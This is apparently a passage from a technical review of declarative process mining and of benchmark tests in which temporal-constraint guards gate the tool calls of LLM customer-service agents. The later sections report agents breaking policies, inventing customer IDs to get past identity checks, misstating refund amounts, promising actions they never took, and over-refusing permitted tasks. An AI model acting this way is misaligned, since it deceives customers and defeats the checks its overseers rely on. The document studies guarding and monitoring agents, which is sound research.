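Maggi and colleagues calculate support by counting runs, while *Visual Drift Detection for Sequence Data Analysis of Business Processes* (2020) counts occurrences of the trigger. An 80% support threshold would keep this rule under one definition and discard it under the other, so a reported threshold is hard to interpret without knowing what the program counted.

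### Thousands of constraints, many of them redundant

In *A Knowledge-Based Integrated Approach for Discovering and Repairing Declare Maps*, Maggi, Bose and van der Aalst (2013) counted the constraints they mined from four logs. One of these, Log D, records a Dutch hospital's treatment of patients with bladder cancer.

| Log | Activities | Runs | Constraints at 60% support | At 80% | At 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
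| A | 12 | 1,104 | 515 | 439 | 174 |
| B | 37 | 221 | 2,647 | 2,248 | 1,767 |
| C | 74 | 223 | 13,625 | 8,885 | 453 |
| D | 152 | 289 | 9,570 | 7,178 | 195 |

Even the log with 12 activities yielded 174 constraints at the strictest threshold. Readers in Haisjackl and colleagues' experiments made mistakes with only 18 to 25 constraints.

Many of these constraints are redundant because others imply them. If N directly follows every R, it also follows every R eventually, so chain response(R, N) makes response(R, N) redundant. Likewise, response(A, R) and response(R, N) together imply response(A, N). Maggi and colleagues removed such redundant constraints from the hospital's models. This cut the number of constraints by 84% at the 60% threshold, but 1,522 remained. At the 100% threshold, it cut the number from 195 to 127. They judged even these reduced models too large to read, and obtained readable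 diagrams only by adding knowledge from outside the log. They sorted a selection of activities into administration, surgery and therapy, then displayed either the constraints within each group or those between groups.

Simple pruning rules miss redundancies that involve several constraints of different kinds. For example, alternate precedence(A, R) requires a fresh approval (A) before each refund (R), so adding "at most one A" makes "at most one R" redundant. Di Ciccio and colleagues find these cases by comparing automata. If the model accepts the same traces with and without a constraint, the constraint is redundant. They applied this test to models from six real logs. A mining program had already pruned the models, but between 25% (5 of 20) and 90% (204 of 226) of the constraints in each model were still redundant.

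The numbers are high partly because a single fact can imply many constraints. If every run contains a notification N, then "if x occurs, N occurs too" is true for every other activity x. In a log with 20 activities, existence(N) therefore implies 19 redundant constraints.

Finding the smallest equivalent model is impractical. For a model of 108 constraints, Di Ciccio and colleagues estimate that an exhaustive search would take about 3 × 10³² checks. Their method needed at most 199 and finished within 40 seconds, but it may leave some redundant constraints in the model. Removing a redundant constraint never changes what the model permits, whereas raising a threshold to get a shorter list can, because the discarded constraints may have ruled something out.

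### Rare triggers and uninteresting rules

Suppose employees paid store credit (C) in one run out of 1,000. If the program counts the runs that satisfy a constraint, response(C, x) scores at least 99.9% for every other activity x, because the 999 runs without C satisfy it vacuously. So does negative response(C, x), which forbids x after C. The program would therefore keep more rules for this rare action than for any other. They would include both response(C, N) and negative response(C, N), which together make store credit a dead activity, meaning that no run can include it without breaking a rule.

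Di Ciccio, Mendling and colleagues, in *On the relevance of a business constraint to an event log*, therefore treat vacuous satisfaction as much less interesting than satisfaction by a run that activates the rule. Deciding which runs count as relevant is not straightforward. Maggi, Montali and colleagues (2016) pointed out that researchers had relied on ad hoc definitions of this idea of relevance rather than a formal one.

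Excluding vacuous runs shortens the list of constraints. In their 2012 study, Maggi and colleagues mined 3,760 requests for civil registry extracts at a Dutch municipality. They tested three templates on 26 activities, which gave 2,028 candidate constraints. Only 45 held non-vacuously in at least 30% of the runs, and 33 in at least 50%.

Filtering by support can discard rules about rare actions. If one run in 100 includes a refund (R) and employees always got an approval (A) first, precedence(A, R) has a run-based support of only 1%, so any ordinary threshold would exclude it. Its confidence is 100%, so someone mining safety rules should rank candidates by confidence and also check how often each one was triggered. If the log contains only five refunds, all approved, the data are still compatible with employees skipping approval up to 45% of the time (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence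 interval). With 300 approved refunds, the limit is 1%.

Confidence can also mislead when an activity is common throughout the log. In a simulated log of insurance claims, 90% of the claims with a notification by phone also had an answered questionnaire. But about 90% of all claims had one, so the phone call made no difference. Maggi and colleagues therefore also calculate an interest factor, which is the support of the rule divided by the product of the supports of its two activities. A value of 1 means the activities occur together as often as chance would predict. With a related measure, they reduced the municipality's model to nine constraints, few enough to read.

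A safety policy needs some of the rules that this filter removes. If employees check identity in every run, precedence(V, R) has a confidence of 100% but an interest factor of exactly 1, because V occurs whether or not a refund follows. An analyst who wants surprising patterns would discard this rule, although it is the one missing from the refund policy.

### Recording errors and contradictions

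At a threshold of 100%, the program keeps only constraints that no run violates, so one recording error can eliminate a rule that employees never broke. Suppose the shop's system fails to record one approval in 1,000. In a log with 1,000 refunds, precedence(A, R) then has a 37% chance of being kept. Some templates are more sensitive to recording errors than others. A stray entry between the refund and the notification violates chain response(R, N) but not response(R, N).

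Errors are especially likely when the log is a reconstruction. Di Ciccio and Mecella (2015), in *On the Discovery of Declarative Control Flows for Artful Processes*, extracted a log from the emails of a colleague who managed European research projects, then mined it with their program MINERful. It found more than 350 constraints with a support above 80%, and its built-in simplification reduced them to about 200. They measured fitness, the extent to which a model accepts the behaviour in the log. With a support threshold of 91% the fitness was 0.82, and it reached 1 only at 99%. A lower threshold keeps true rules that the log violates only because of errors, but it also keeps rules that employees broke on purpose.

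A mined model can contain contradictory constraints if the threshold for keeping a constraint is below 100%. At 100%, every run in the log satisfies every constraint, so the constraints can't contradict each other. At a lower threshold, different runs may violate different constraints. Suppose 40 of 100 runs issue only a refund (R), 40 issue only store credit (C) and 20 issue both. A 60% threshold keeps existence(R), existence(C) and not-coexistence(R, C), although no run can satisfy all three.

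A high threshold limits the risk of contradictory constraints if the program counts the runs that satisfy each constraint. Every run violates at least one constraint in a contradictory set, so the shares of runs that violate each constraint must add up to at least 100%. At a threshold of 75%, each constraint fails in at most a quarter of the runs, so a contradictory set must contain at least four constraints.

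Counting events instead of runs removes this protection. Di Ciccio and colleagues mined a Dutch financial institution's log of 13,087 loan applications and kept constraints with a support above 75%, since they did not know how many errors the log contained. MINERful, which counts events, returned 306 constraints, including two sets of three that were each contradictory. In one set, the first constraint required work on completing an application to come directly after its pre-acceptance, the second forbade this, and the third required a pre-acceptance in every run. Both opposing constraints could pass the 75% threshold, presumably because most pre-acceptances led directly to that work, while most log entries for the work came directly after something else. Removing the contradictions and 174 redundant constraints left 130.

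Declare Maps Miner did not have this problem. With the same thresholds, it found 69 constraints in the loan log, 28 of them redundant and none contradictory.

### A perfect fit that forbids little

A model can have perfect fitness and still be useless as a boundary. A model with no constraints accepts every trace, so it fits any log. The shop's four constraints would fit any log of correctly handled refunds, but they also accept ⟨A, R, N⟩.

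Depending on the settings, Declare Maps Miner produced either 44 constraints or five from the email log, which has 13 activities, and both models had a fitness of 1. Each constraint covers at most two activities, so the five-constraint model let at least three activities occur at any time and any number of times. At a looser setting, MINERful returned 188 constraints, which restricted much more but fitted the log less well.

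To detect excess permissiveness, an analyst needs a second score, precision, which measures how much of the behaviour that a model permits also appears in the log. The tool available to Di Ciccio and Mecella measured only fitness. *Declarative Process Mining with MINERful, Reloaded* (Iacometta and Di Ciccio, 2025) presents the current version of MINERful with a healthcare log. This version can also generate traces by simulating a model, and a reviewer can then approve or forbid any that never occurred in the log.

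### Where declarative miners do well

Entrants in a discovery contest must decide which traces belong to a process and which do not. *DisCoveR* (Back, Slaats and colleagues, 2020) reports that its declarative miner classified an average of 96.2% of traces correctly in the 2019 Process Discovery Contest and took second place. A model that permitted far too much could not have scored so well. Still, misclassifying about one trace in 26 would be a lot for a gate that controls payments, and a business that mines its own records has no correct classifications to check the results against.

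Mining speed is no longer much of an obstacle. MINERful mined the loan log's 262,200 events in three seconds and a hospital log with 624 activities in under four and a half minutes. Declare Maps Miner took nearly nine minutes on the loan log and just over two hours on the hospital log. DisCoveR's running time grows in proportion to the number of events, and Back and colleagues found it ten to a hundred times faster than the declarative miners they compared it with.

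Constraints also suit logs in which several procedures run at once. Suppose the refund procedure always sends the notification (N) as its next step after the payment (R), while a separate procedure records returned stock. In the combined trace, a stock entry may fall between R and N. Alman and colleagues explain that most procedural miners depend on pairs of activities that frequently follow each other directly, so such entries obscure the link. Response(R, N) holds whatever comes between them. An analyst could split the log by procedure, but would need to know beforehand which activities belong to which.

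Supporters of constraints see no alternative to them for highly variable processes. Maggi and colleagues write that bladder cancer treatment varies too much for anyone to create or discover a procedural model of it. But they report no attempt to do either, and their own method produced a readable result only with the hand-made groups of activities.

### DCR graphs in Danish public administration

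Most organisations have never used a declarative model. Back and colleagues describe the workflow notation BPMN as the de facto standard, with a choice of commercial tools for drawing, running and mining models. They think a key obstacle for declarative approaches is the lack of a standard notation that experts in law or social work could understand.

The main exception is DCR graphs, the constraint notation from the simulation studies. Researchers developed it after finding Declare not expressive enough for industrial cases. A DCR graph records three facts about each activity: whether it has happened, whether it is pending, and whether it is included in the process. Four relations connect the activities. A condition from A to R makes the refund wait for the approval. A response from R to N makes the notification pending after every refund. The other two relations exclude an activity or include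 it again, so a refund that excludes itself can happen only once. A run may end when no included activity is pending.

This makes a model easy to simulate, because each step visibly changes the three facts. But a condition applies only while its activity is included. If another step excludes A, the condition lapses and the agent can pay without approval. An author who uses exclusion to tidy up a closed case could disable a safeguard by accident.

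According to Back and colleagues, the software company KMD had built a DCR engine into two case-management products by 2020. Danish municipalities used one for work such as building permits. More than 70% of Danish central government institutions used the other, including the tax authorities, the military and the largest public universities. Fujitsu was adding the engine to a system for more than a tenth of the municipalities. This adoption shows that constraints can run routine administration on a national scale, although the percentages measure how many institutions have the product, not how many cases DCR rules govern. One of the paper's four authors also works for DCR Solutions, which has a commercial interest in the notation.

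Declarative models appeal to public bodies largely because they promise easier maintenance. When a law changes, someone has to check by hand whether a standardised procedure still complies, and commercial workflow tools do not check this. The EcoKnow research project set out in 2017 to test whether institutions could maintain DCR models themselves instead of relying on their software vendors. Halfway through the project, Back and colleagues considered this hypothesis partially validated.

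In their method, modellers list the activities and roles, simulate scenarios that they do and do not want to allow, and then look for rules that separate the two groups. A mining algorithm can suggest those rules from a handful of scenarios, quickly enough for the modeller to keep working. The scenarios also serve as test cases and, unlike an ordinary log, include runs that somebody has marked as unacceptable.

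### From what staff did to what an agent may do

A program can also maintain a model by comparing it with recent records. Maggi and colleagues used a program to adjust a hand-made model of the bladder cancer process to the hospital's log, with a support threshold of 80%. The original model allowed a certain bladder operation only after a preoperative screening. The program strengthened this precedence to a succession, which also requires the operation to follow every screening.

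The change is reasonable as a description of what usually happened, but as a rule it would oblige the surgeons to operate on every patient they had screened, including those the screening showed to be unfit for surgery. The refund policy could change in the same way. If employees nearly always paid the refund once they had an approval, the program would turn precedence(A, R) into succession(A, R).

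Keeping only the constraints that no run has violated does not solve this. Di Ciccio and Mecella asked the owner of the mailbox to judge each constraint that MINERful had mined from the emails. The owner accepted about 80% of them as right (the paper gives 79%, but the percentages in its chart add up to 76%), including 14 that were surprising, and called seven unreasonable. More than 85% of the rejected constraints had a support of 100%, meaning that no run in the log had violated them. Confidence and interest factor separated right constraints from wrong ones better than support did, but both measure only what happened in the log.

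Mining can also miss rules that the business needs. If employees skipped the identity check in a third of all refunds, a miner that keeps only rules followed in at least 75% of cases would drop the rule requiring it. If they always skipped it, the log would contain no evidence of the rule. An agent trained or constrained by the mined model would then be allowed to skip the check too. Logs from an agent that already runs behind a gate have a different bias, because they will confirm every rule the gate enforces, whether or not the shop still needs that rule.

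A run that is missing from the log is not necessarily forbidden, either. Some mining methods treat everything outside the log as a negative example, which Maggi and colleagues reject as unrealistic because a log contains only examples of what can happen. If no customer has ever asked for a refund half in cash and half in store credit, the shop cannot learn from the log whether to allow it.

Alman and colleagues consider mining alone unlikely to yield a complete and accurate process frame, because historical records contain noise, rare cases and systematic mistakes. They recommend using it only to produce a first draft. People can mine an overview of the process and add valid behaviour too rare to appear in it, or they can mine a permissive model that accepts everything in the log and add constraints until it excludes what the organisation does not want. The permissive model accepts every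 recorded violation, so someone has to recognise those runs as violations.

A log is mainly evidence for what Calvanese and colleagues call the operational frame, but the people who write the norms can also use it to find questions to investigate. Suppose the shop's records show that employees always checked identity before paying and always looked up the order before asking for approval. A manager would presumably make the first pattern, precedence(V, R), binding at once. The manager would need to investigate the second, precedence(L, A), before doing the same, since employees may have looked up the order only because their software opened on that screen.

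## Tests of temporal constraints on language-model agents

In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested how language models behave when a gate refuses their calls, which cannot be predicted from a log of employees' work. Most of the tests used simulated customer service. The usual benchmark is τ-bench, in which one model plays the customer and another the agent. The agent gets a written policy, some tools and a database of orders or flights, and it passes a task if the database ends up in the right state. A later version, τ²-bench, adds telecom support, where only the customer can carry out some of the steps.

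### Agent-C on retail and airline tasks

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C, which checks each proposed call with a solver, on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench. They wrote the rules by hand and ran each task three times. In the table, conformance is the share of runs that break no rule. Task success counts only those runs that also complete the task.

| Model and tasks | Conformance without Agent-C | With Agent-C | Success without Agent-C | With Agent-C |
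|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 100% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 100% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 100% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 100% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

In the paper's headline figures, conformance rises from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. These averages include 34 extra tasks in which the simulated customer tries to make the agent break the policy. On the ordinary tasks alone, both models start higher, at about 86%.

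The conference abstract by Kamath and colleagues reports that success on the ordinary tasks rose from 66.1% to 69.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 61.0% to 64.3% for GPT-5. (Another version of the abstract gives higher figures, which do not match the results for the two domains.) Part of the rise follows from the definition of success. A run in which the agent completes a return but skips the identity check counts as a failure, and the same return counts as a success if the gate makes the agent check first. The figures therefore don't show that Agent-C helps agents complete more tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke a rule in 30% of the airline runs, and preventing all these violations raised success by only 1.5 percentage points.

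Smaller models gained much more. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, completed 26% of the retail tasks within the rules on its own and 53% with Agent-C. Qwen3-8B, a quarter of the size, completed 42% with Agent-C, more than the larger model did without it. On the same tasks, Qwen3-32B completed 37% with the rule-based guard AgentSpec and only 10% with DynaGuard, which uses a language model as a judge. On the airline tasks, it completed 39% with AgentSpec and 36% with Agent-C, but a fifth of the AgentSpec runs broke a rule. The average run of Qwen3-32B took 480 seconds with Agent-C and 333 without a guard.

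*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports gains on τ²-bench with FORGE, another system that checks calls against coded rules. Average success rose by 31 percentage points in airline service and 8 in retail. These figures cover only cases where FORGE refused at least one call, so the gain over all tasks was presumably smaller. FORGE's rules can express precedence, which requires an earlier action, but not response, which requires a later one.

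### What 100% conformance means

Agent-C refuses every call that its rules forbid. A score of 100% therefore confirms that the software works as proved, but not that the rules capture the policy. The rules that a language model wrote for Agent-C also scored 100%, even though their condition on opening customer profiles was loose.

The policy requires the agent to get the customer's explicit approval before certain changes, but the trace contains just the tool calls, not the conversation. Kamath and colleagues therefore added a tool, *action_confirmed*, that only records the approval. The rule requires a call to this tool before the change, so an agent that made the call without asking the customer would still conform.

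Measuring compliance with the policy itself would require people to judge the conversations against the written text, without using the encoded rules.

### ContrAgent on seven service domains

Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on SOPBench, a benchmark that covers a bank, a motor vehicle office, a healthcare provider, a hotel, a library, a university and an online market. Each task gives the agent a goal that the organisation's procedure either permits or forbids. Success is the share of permitted goals the agent achieves, and safety is the share of forbidden goals it is stopped from achieving. The agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash and attempted 40 tasks in each domain.

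| Set-up | Success | Safety | Median extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure and no guard | 91% | 32% | |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.91 s |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.14 s |

The prompt and the judge were safe largely because they also blocked legitimate requests. ContrAgent adds nothing to the prompt, so its agent learned about a rule only when the gate refused a call. Learning this way was usually enough for the agent to finish a permitted task.

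The averages hide a large effect of the number of rules. Each cell below gives success, then safety, in per cent.

| Rules that apply to the task | No guard | Prompt | Judge | ContrAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 93 / 79 | 87 / 100 | 68 / 100 | 78 / 100 |
| 3–4 | 82 / 44 | 62 / 98 | 26 / 98 | 77 / 100 |
| 5–6 | 84 / 29 | 73 / 83 | 12 / 100 | 86 / 100 |
| 7–9 | 90 / 10 | 48 / 90 | 12 / 100 | 83 / 92 |
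| 10 or more | 100 / 0 | 18 / 84 | 6 / 96 | 100 / 100 |

With one or two rules, the prompt was as safe as ContrAgent and let the agent complete more permitted tasks. An organisation with a policy this short might gain little from a gate if its model follows instructions well. With ten or more rules, the prompted agent refused most of the tasks it should have done.

Safety also depends more on the model with prompting than with ContrAgent. When Xiao and colleagues switched to the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the prompted agent's safety fell from 94% to 45%, while ContrAgent's stayed at 98%. ContrAgent did not make up for the weaker model's lack of skill, and success under its rules fell from 90% to 68%.

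A further experiment weakens confidence in the 98% figure. Xiao and colleagues applied the same contracts to recorded SOPBench runs from 23 models. The contracts caught about 75% of the 5,435 unsafe runs, but only 55% of the 95 from Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model used in the live test. The live tasks probably contained fewer violations of the kinds that the contracts miss. Xiao and colleagues attribute the misses to gaps in the contracts, because reading the most influential fact in each trace perfectly would have raised the share caught by only 0.3 points. Under an open-world reading, violations that fall into these gaps go undetected. For 19 of the 23 models, the contracts raised false alarms on under 1% of safe runs.

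Two of the three authors work for Sponsio Labs, and ContrAgent grew out of the company's open-source software. Nobody without a stake in the product has yet repeated the comparison.

### Language models as guards

Language models sometimes work well as guards, despite the judge's poor result on SOPBench. In *Data Flow Control* (2026), GPT-5.2 made no mistakes when it checked 1,000 database updates against a rule with three states. A coded version of the rule was equally accurate and about a hundred times faster. In *OSGuard* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro Preview guarded an agent that operated a desktop computer, where it is harder to say in advance which actions are unsafe. The guard reduced the share of tasks completed unsafely from 37.8% to 33.3% and left the share completed safely at 62.2%.

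*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) reports a τ-bench test of agents with a guard that blocked forbidden actions. Even when the guard stopped nearly all of these actions, the agents seldom completed a task safely. They often invented a customer ID to get past the identity check, and after a refusal they completed the task in at most 21% of runs. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* bases its warning about blocking on this test.

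This result is limited evidence about temporal constraints. The test used two small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, each acting as both agent and guard. If the guard still objected after three attempts, the system executed the last call anyway. Agent-C never executes a refused call, and with a model of similar size it completed 42% of the retail tasks within its rules. The two tests used different rules and different simulated customers, so the comparison is rough, but a gate does not have to ruin an agent's performance.

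### AgentLTL: gating and training

Elkoussy and Perez tested their rule language, AgentLTL, on artificial procedures. The tools have names such as *tool_a* and do simple arithmetic, so a model needs no outside knowledge. The 12 types of task involve loops, branches and lists, and the longest require 50 tool calls. For each task, a program derived constraints from a correct reference trace. These constraints are written in temporal logic, but they fix the order, number and arguments of the calls, so in effect they prescribe a workflow. The test therefore measures how closely a model follows a set procedure, not how well it chooses its own steps within a few rules.

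The compliance score is the share of constraints that a run satisfies, weighted by importance. Elkoussy and Perez compared three settings. In the baseline, nothing intervened. Block-and-warn refused a violating call but let it through if the model repeated it unchanged. Soft-block ended the run after three violations of the same constraint.

| Model | Baseline | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|
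| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Block-and-warn improved compliance in five of the seven models and reduced it in the other two, which had the highest scores without it. Soft-block lowered the scores of three models, because a run that ends early cannot meet its remaining requirements. Elkoussy and Perez add that stopping a real transaction halfway may do harm. They have no general account of when enforcement helps.

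The same score can also be used to train models. Elkoussy and Perez trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, by reinforcement learning on 300 simpler tasks, rewarding runs that scored well. They then tested it on tasks that were not in its training set.

| Test tasks | Compliance before | After | Correct answers before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two procedures left out of training | 0.628 | 0.803 | 7.7% | 46.2% |
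| Familiar procedures with new tool names | 0.647 | 0.772 | 23.1% | 61.5% |
| Full benchmark | 0.562 | 0.775 | 13.4% | 57.2% |

On the full benchmark, the trained model also averaged only 9 calls per task, down from about 50. The improvement on unfamiliar procedures and tool names suggests that the model learned something general about following a procedure. But the compliance score made up only half the reward. The rest came from correct answers and similarity to the reference trace, so the improvement can't be attributed to the constraints alone. The experiment also covered only one model. Training makes violations less likely but, unlike a gate, does not rule any out.

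### Correct outcomes from broken procedures

Agents in these tests repeatedly reached the right result while violating the constraints. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 94% of the AgentLTL tasks correctly in the baseline but satisfied only 15% of the constraints on the overall order of calls. In a second experiment, Elkoussy and Perez asked models where particular functions were defined in public software projects and gave them tools for reading the files. The rule was that every name and file path in an answer must have appeared in a tool's output. Qwen3.5-397B answered about half the questions correctly, but none of those answers satisfied the rule, apparently because the model was relying on memory. When the researchers told the models to use only retrieved evidence, more answers passed, but most of the additional ones were refusals, which satisfy the rule only because they name no files.

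Xiao and colleagues checked recorded τ²-bench runs of customer-service agents against 37 rules. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved between 25% and 60% of the tasks on all four attempts, depending on the domain, but it never solved a task on all four without breaking a rule. Nearly all the violations were of a rule against messaging the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. With that rule excluded, its share of tasks solved in full compliance rose from zero to 59% in retail, 26% in airline service and 19% in telecom. A compliance figure therefore means little unless readers know which rules the agents broke. Other violations were more serious. In telecom, for example, o4-mini often acted before looking up the customer's data usage.

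In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), of the travel technology company Amadeus, examined what agents said as well as what they did. They used GPT-5 to judge runs by three models on τ-bench. It found violations in 27% to 78% of the runs that the benchmark had counted as successes. GPT-5's own runs had the fewest violations and Mistral-Large-3's had the most. The researchers read all 131 flagged airline runs and confirmed about 94% of them.

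### What a tool-call record cannot show

Many of the violations that Cao and colleagues found involve no forbidden call. In the airline runs, misstatements of the policy or the customer's data made up 35% of GPT-5's errors, 55% of Mistral-Large-3's and 65% of Kimi-K2-Thinking's. Mistral-Large-3, for instance, got refund amounts wrong and invented flight details. GPT-5 sometimes promised to do something after the customer had confirmed it and then never called the tool. A response constraint triggered by a tool call cannot catch this, because the promise exists only in the conversation.

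Xiao and colleagues' 37 rules for τ²-bench don't use facts that exist only in a database, so a run could have satisfied all of them and still broken the policy.

Even complete data may not help if a tool call looks legitimate. Suppose a customer claims that a coat arrived torn, and the shop's agent verifies the customer, looks up the order, gets approval and refunds the correct amount. The trace is the same whether or not the coat was torn. The attacks that ContrAgent missed in recorded runs show both weaknesses, since 82% involved no malicious tool call and the rest used arguments that were legitimate in themselves.

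A guard that reads the text can catch some unsafe behavior that a tool-call monitor misses. Xiao and colleagues also ran ContrAgent on R-Judge, a set of 571 agent records, and it caught 87% of the unsafe ones. The records it missed were unsafe because of their content, not the order of actions. A language-model judge with a memory of earlier cases did better overall.

### Workflows and guards on the same tasks

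None of these tests compares a workflow-driven agent with an agent bounded by temporal constraints on the same tasks, which is the comparison an organisation choosing between the two approaches would want. Most studies of workflows compare them with instructions in a prompt. *FlowBench* (2024), an early example, tested how well agents plan across 51 scenarios when given workflow knowledge in different formats. In *Beyond IVR* (2026), GPT-4o scored 0.717 on following a business procedure when a workflow supplied its instructions step by step, and 0.564 when one prompt contained the whole policy. In *Blueprint First, Model Second*, Qiu, Ye and colleagues (2025) wrote the workflow as code and called the model only for subtasks, which reduced constraint violations from 275 to 11. These results favour workflows over prompts, but ContrAgent also outperformed prompts.

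*Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (Lim, Bin Sharudin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. It tests three agents on the same 97 banking tasks, using five models. One agent had only the standard prompt. The "declarative" agent of the title also had written guidance called skill files, which have no formal meaning and enforce nothing. The third followed a state machine, a workflow in which code decides the current phase and allows only certain tools in each.

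The state machine lowered task success for four of the five models. It was also meant to make the agent verify the customer before changing any data, but this protection failed if the program misidentified the conversation's phase. Lim and colleagues then attached the same requirement directly to the tools that change data. Unauthorised changes fell to 0 of 467, and task success did not suffer. The requirement is a precedence constraint, so in this case a constraint on the call worked better than a workflow meant to guarantee the same thing. However, the test covers only one rule and one state machine, and a better-designed workflow might have done less damage.

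In *PolicyGuide*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) found a case where guarding calls is not enough. They compared an unguarded agent with agents helped by PolicyGuard or PolicyGuide, using GPT 5.4 throughout. PolicyGuard is a language model that goes through a checklist whenever the agent proposes to change data. PolicyGuide turns the policy into a workflow graph, and a second model tracks the conversation's position in the graph and alerts the agent to the missing step. The table gives the share of τ²-bench tasks that each agent solved on all four attempts.

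| Set-up | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 46.0% | 59.6% | 19.3% |
| PolicyGuard (checks individual calls) | 58.0% | 60.5% | 20.2% |
| PolicyGuide (tracks a workflow) | 62.0% | 61.4% | 61.4% |

The workflow made a large difference only in telecom. Kang and colleagues found that 54% of the requirements in the telecom policy prescribe ordered steps, compared with under 5% in the airline and retail policies. To solve a phone problem, the agent has to diagnose it, tell the customer what to try and check the result, and it may do all this without proposing a change that PolicyGuard would check. In airline and retail service, most requirements are conditions that must hold before a particular tool call, and checking the call worked nearly as well as the workflow. PolicyGuard even did better than the workflow at refusing forbidden airline requests, scoring 100% against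 92%.

PolicyGuard does not use temporal constraints. A temporal monitor would observe every tool call, including lookups, and might do better in telecom. But it would still miss instructions that the agent gives in conversation, and refusing a wrong step doesn't indicate which step to try next.

PolicyGuide's benefit came from having something outside the agent keep track of the procedure, not just from having a workflow. On 40 of the telecom tasks, FlowAgent, which steers the agent through a workflow and can reject invalid moves, solved 35.0%, compared with 32.5% for PolicyGuard and 67.5% for PolicyGuide. When Kang and colleagues put PolicyGuide's graph into the agent's own prompt and removed the second model, the agent solved 35.0% of 40 retail tasks, down from 57.5% with no graph.

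### Newer models

None of these tests includes a model from late 2026. The most recent models tested are GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in PolicyGuide, and Kimi-K2.6 and the two DeepSeek-V4 models in AgentLTL. The main results in Agent-C and ContrAgent come from models released in 2025.

Stronger models may gain less from a gate. Of the recorded SOPBench runs that Xiao and colleagues sampled, 417 by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 14 by GPT-5 were unsafe. A gate would still provide a guarantee that a model's good record cannot, but the improvements in the Agent-C and ContrAgent tests may not carry over to stronger models. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* gives its lowest certainty rating to the evidence for seven of the field's nine main claims, which means further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures.

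## Combining fixed procedures with open constraints

An organisation can bound different parts of a job in different ways. Kang and colleagues' tests suggest that a workflow suits ordered steps, while checks on individual calls can be enough elsewhere. A refund desk has both kinds of work. The shop wants approval and payment to follow a fixed order, but cares much less about when the agent writes to the customer.

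Hybrid models contain both procedures and constraints. One of the earliest, from 2001, was a workflow with "pockets of flexibility", where people decided the details during the run. Such a hybrid is nested, so each part of the process is either fixed or open. Alman and colleagues propose the reverse, "pockets of rigidity", where constraints govern the process and procedures replace them in the parts that leave little choice. Procedures and constraints may also overlap, so that both govern the same action.

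### Each specification judges its own activities

Alman and colleagues define a process specification as a pair ⟨Σ, P⟩. Σ is a finite set of activities, called the specification's alphabet, and P describes, in any notation, which traces over those activities the specification accepts. A process frame is a finite set of such pairs, ⟨Σ₁, P₁⟩ to ⟨Σₙ, Pₙ⟩.

The projection of a trace ρ on a specification's alphabet Σᵢ, written ρ|Σᵢ, keeps only the actions in Σᵢ. For example, the projection of ⟨V, L, A, R, N⟩ on {A, R} is ⟨A, R⟩. The frame accepts ρ if every specification accepts its own projection. During a run, an action therefore advances every specification whose alphabet contains it and leaves the others unchanged, which gives a Petri net an open-world reading.

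Projections explain the hidden dependency in Alman and colleagues' example, where response(B, K) links two small Petri nets. Net m1 allows B at most once, and net m2 allows K followed by L, once each, or neither. If a run starts with K and continues with B, m2 ignores B, which is not in its alphabet. The projection on {B, K} is now ⟨K, B⟩, so the constraint requires another K, which m2 no longer allows. Starting with K therefore rules out B. (A later passage in the paper names A instead of B, which would be right only if m1 never allowed A without B.)

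If B comes first, the run can continue with K and L. An action from m1 may fall between K and L, because the run's projection onto m2's alphabet is still ⟨K, L⟩.

### The refund desk as a hybrid

The shop could model approval and payment as a small net with the alphabet {A, R}. A comes first and R second, but the case may end before A, after A or after R, so the net accepts ⟨⟩, ⟨A⟩ and ⟨A, R⟩. If it accepted only ⟨A, R⟩, the agent would have to refund every customer. The constraints precedence(V, L), precedence(L, R) and response(R, N) cover the rest.

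| Trace | On {A, R}, for the net | On {V, L} | On {L, R} | On {R, N} | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ⟨V, L, N⟩ | ⟨⟩ | ⟨V, L⟩ | ⟨L⟩ | ⟨N⟩ | Accepts |
| ⟨V, N, L, A, R, N⟩ | ⟨A, R⟩ | ⟨V, L⟩ | ⟨L, R⟩ | ⟨N, R, N⟩ | Accepts |
| ⟨A, R, N⟩ | ⟨A, R⟩ | ⟨⟩ | ⟨R⟩ | ⟨R, N⟩ | Rejects, because of precedence(L, R) |
| ⟨V, L, A, R, R, N⟩ | ⟨A, R, R⟩ | ⟨V, L⟩ | ⟨L, R, R⟩ | ⟨R, R, N⟩ | Rejects, because of the net |

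For two steps, the net has no real advantage over precedence(A, R) with a limit of one on each action. It is useful if payment becomes a longer procedure, such as reserving the money, getting a second signature, releasing the money and entering it in the accounts.

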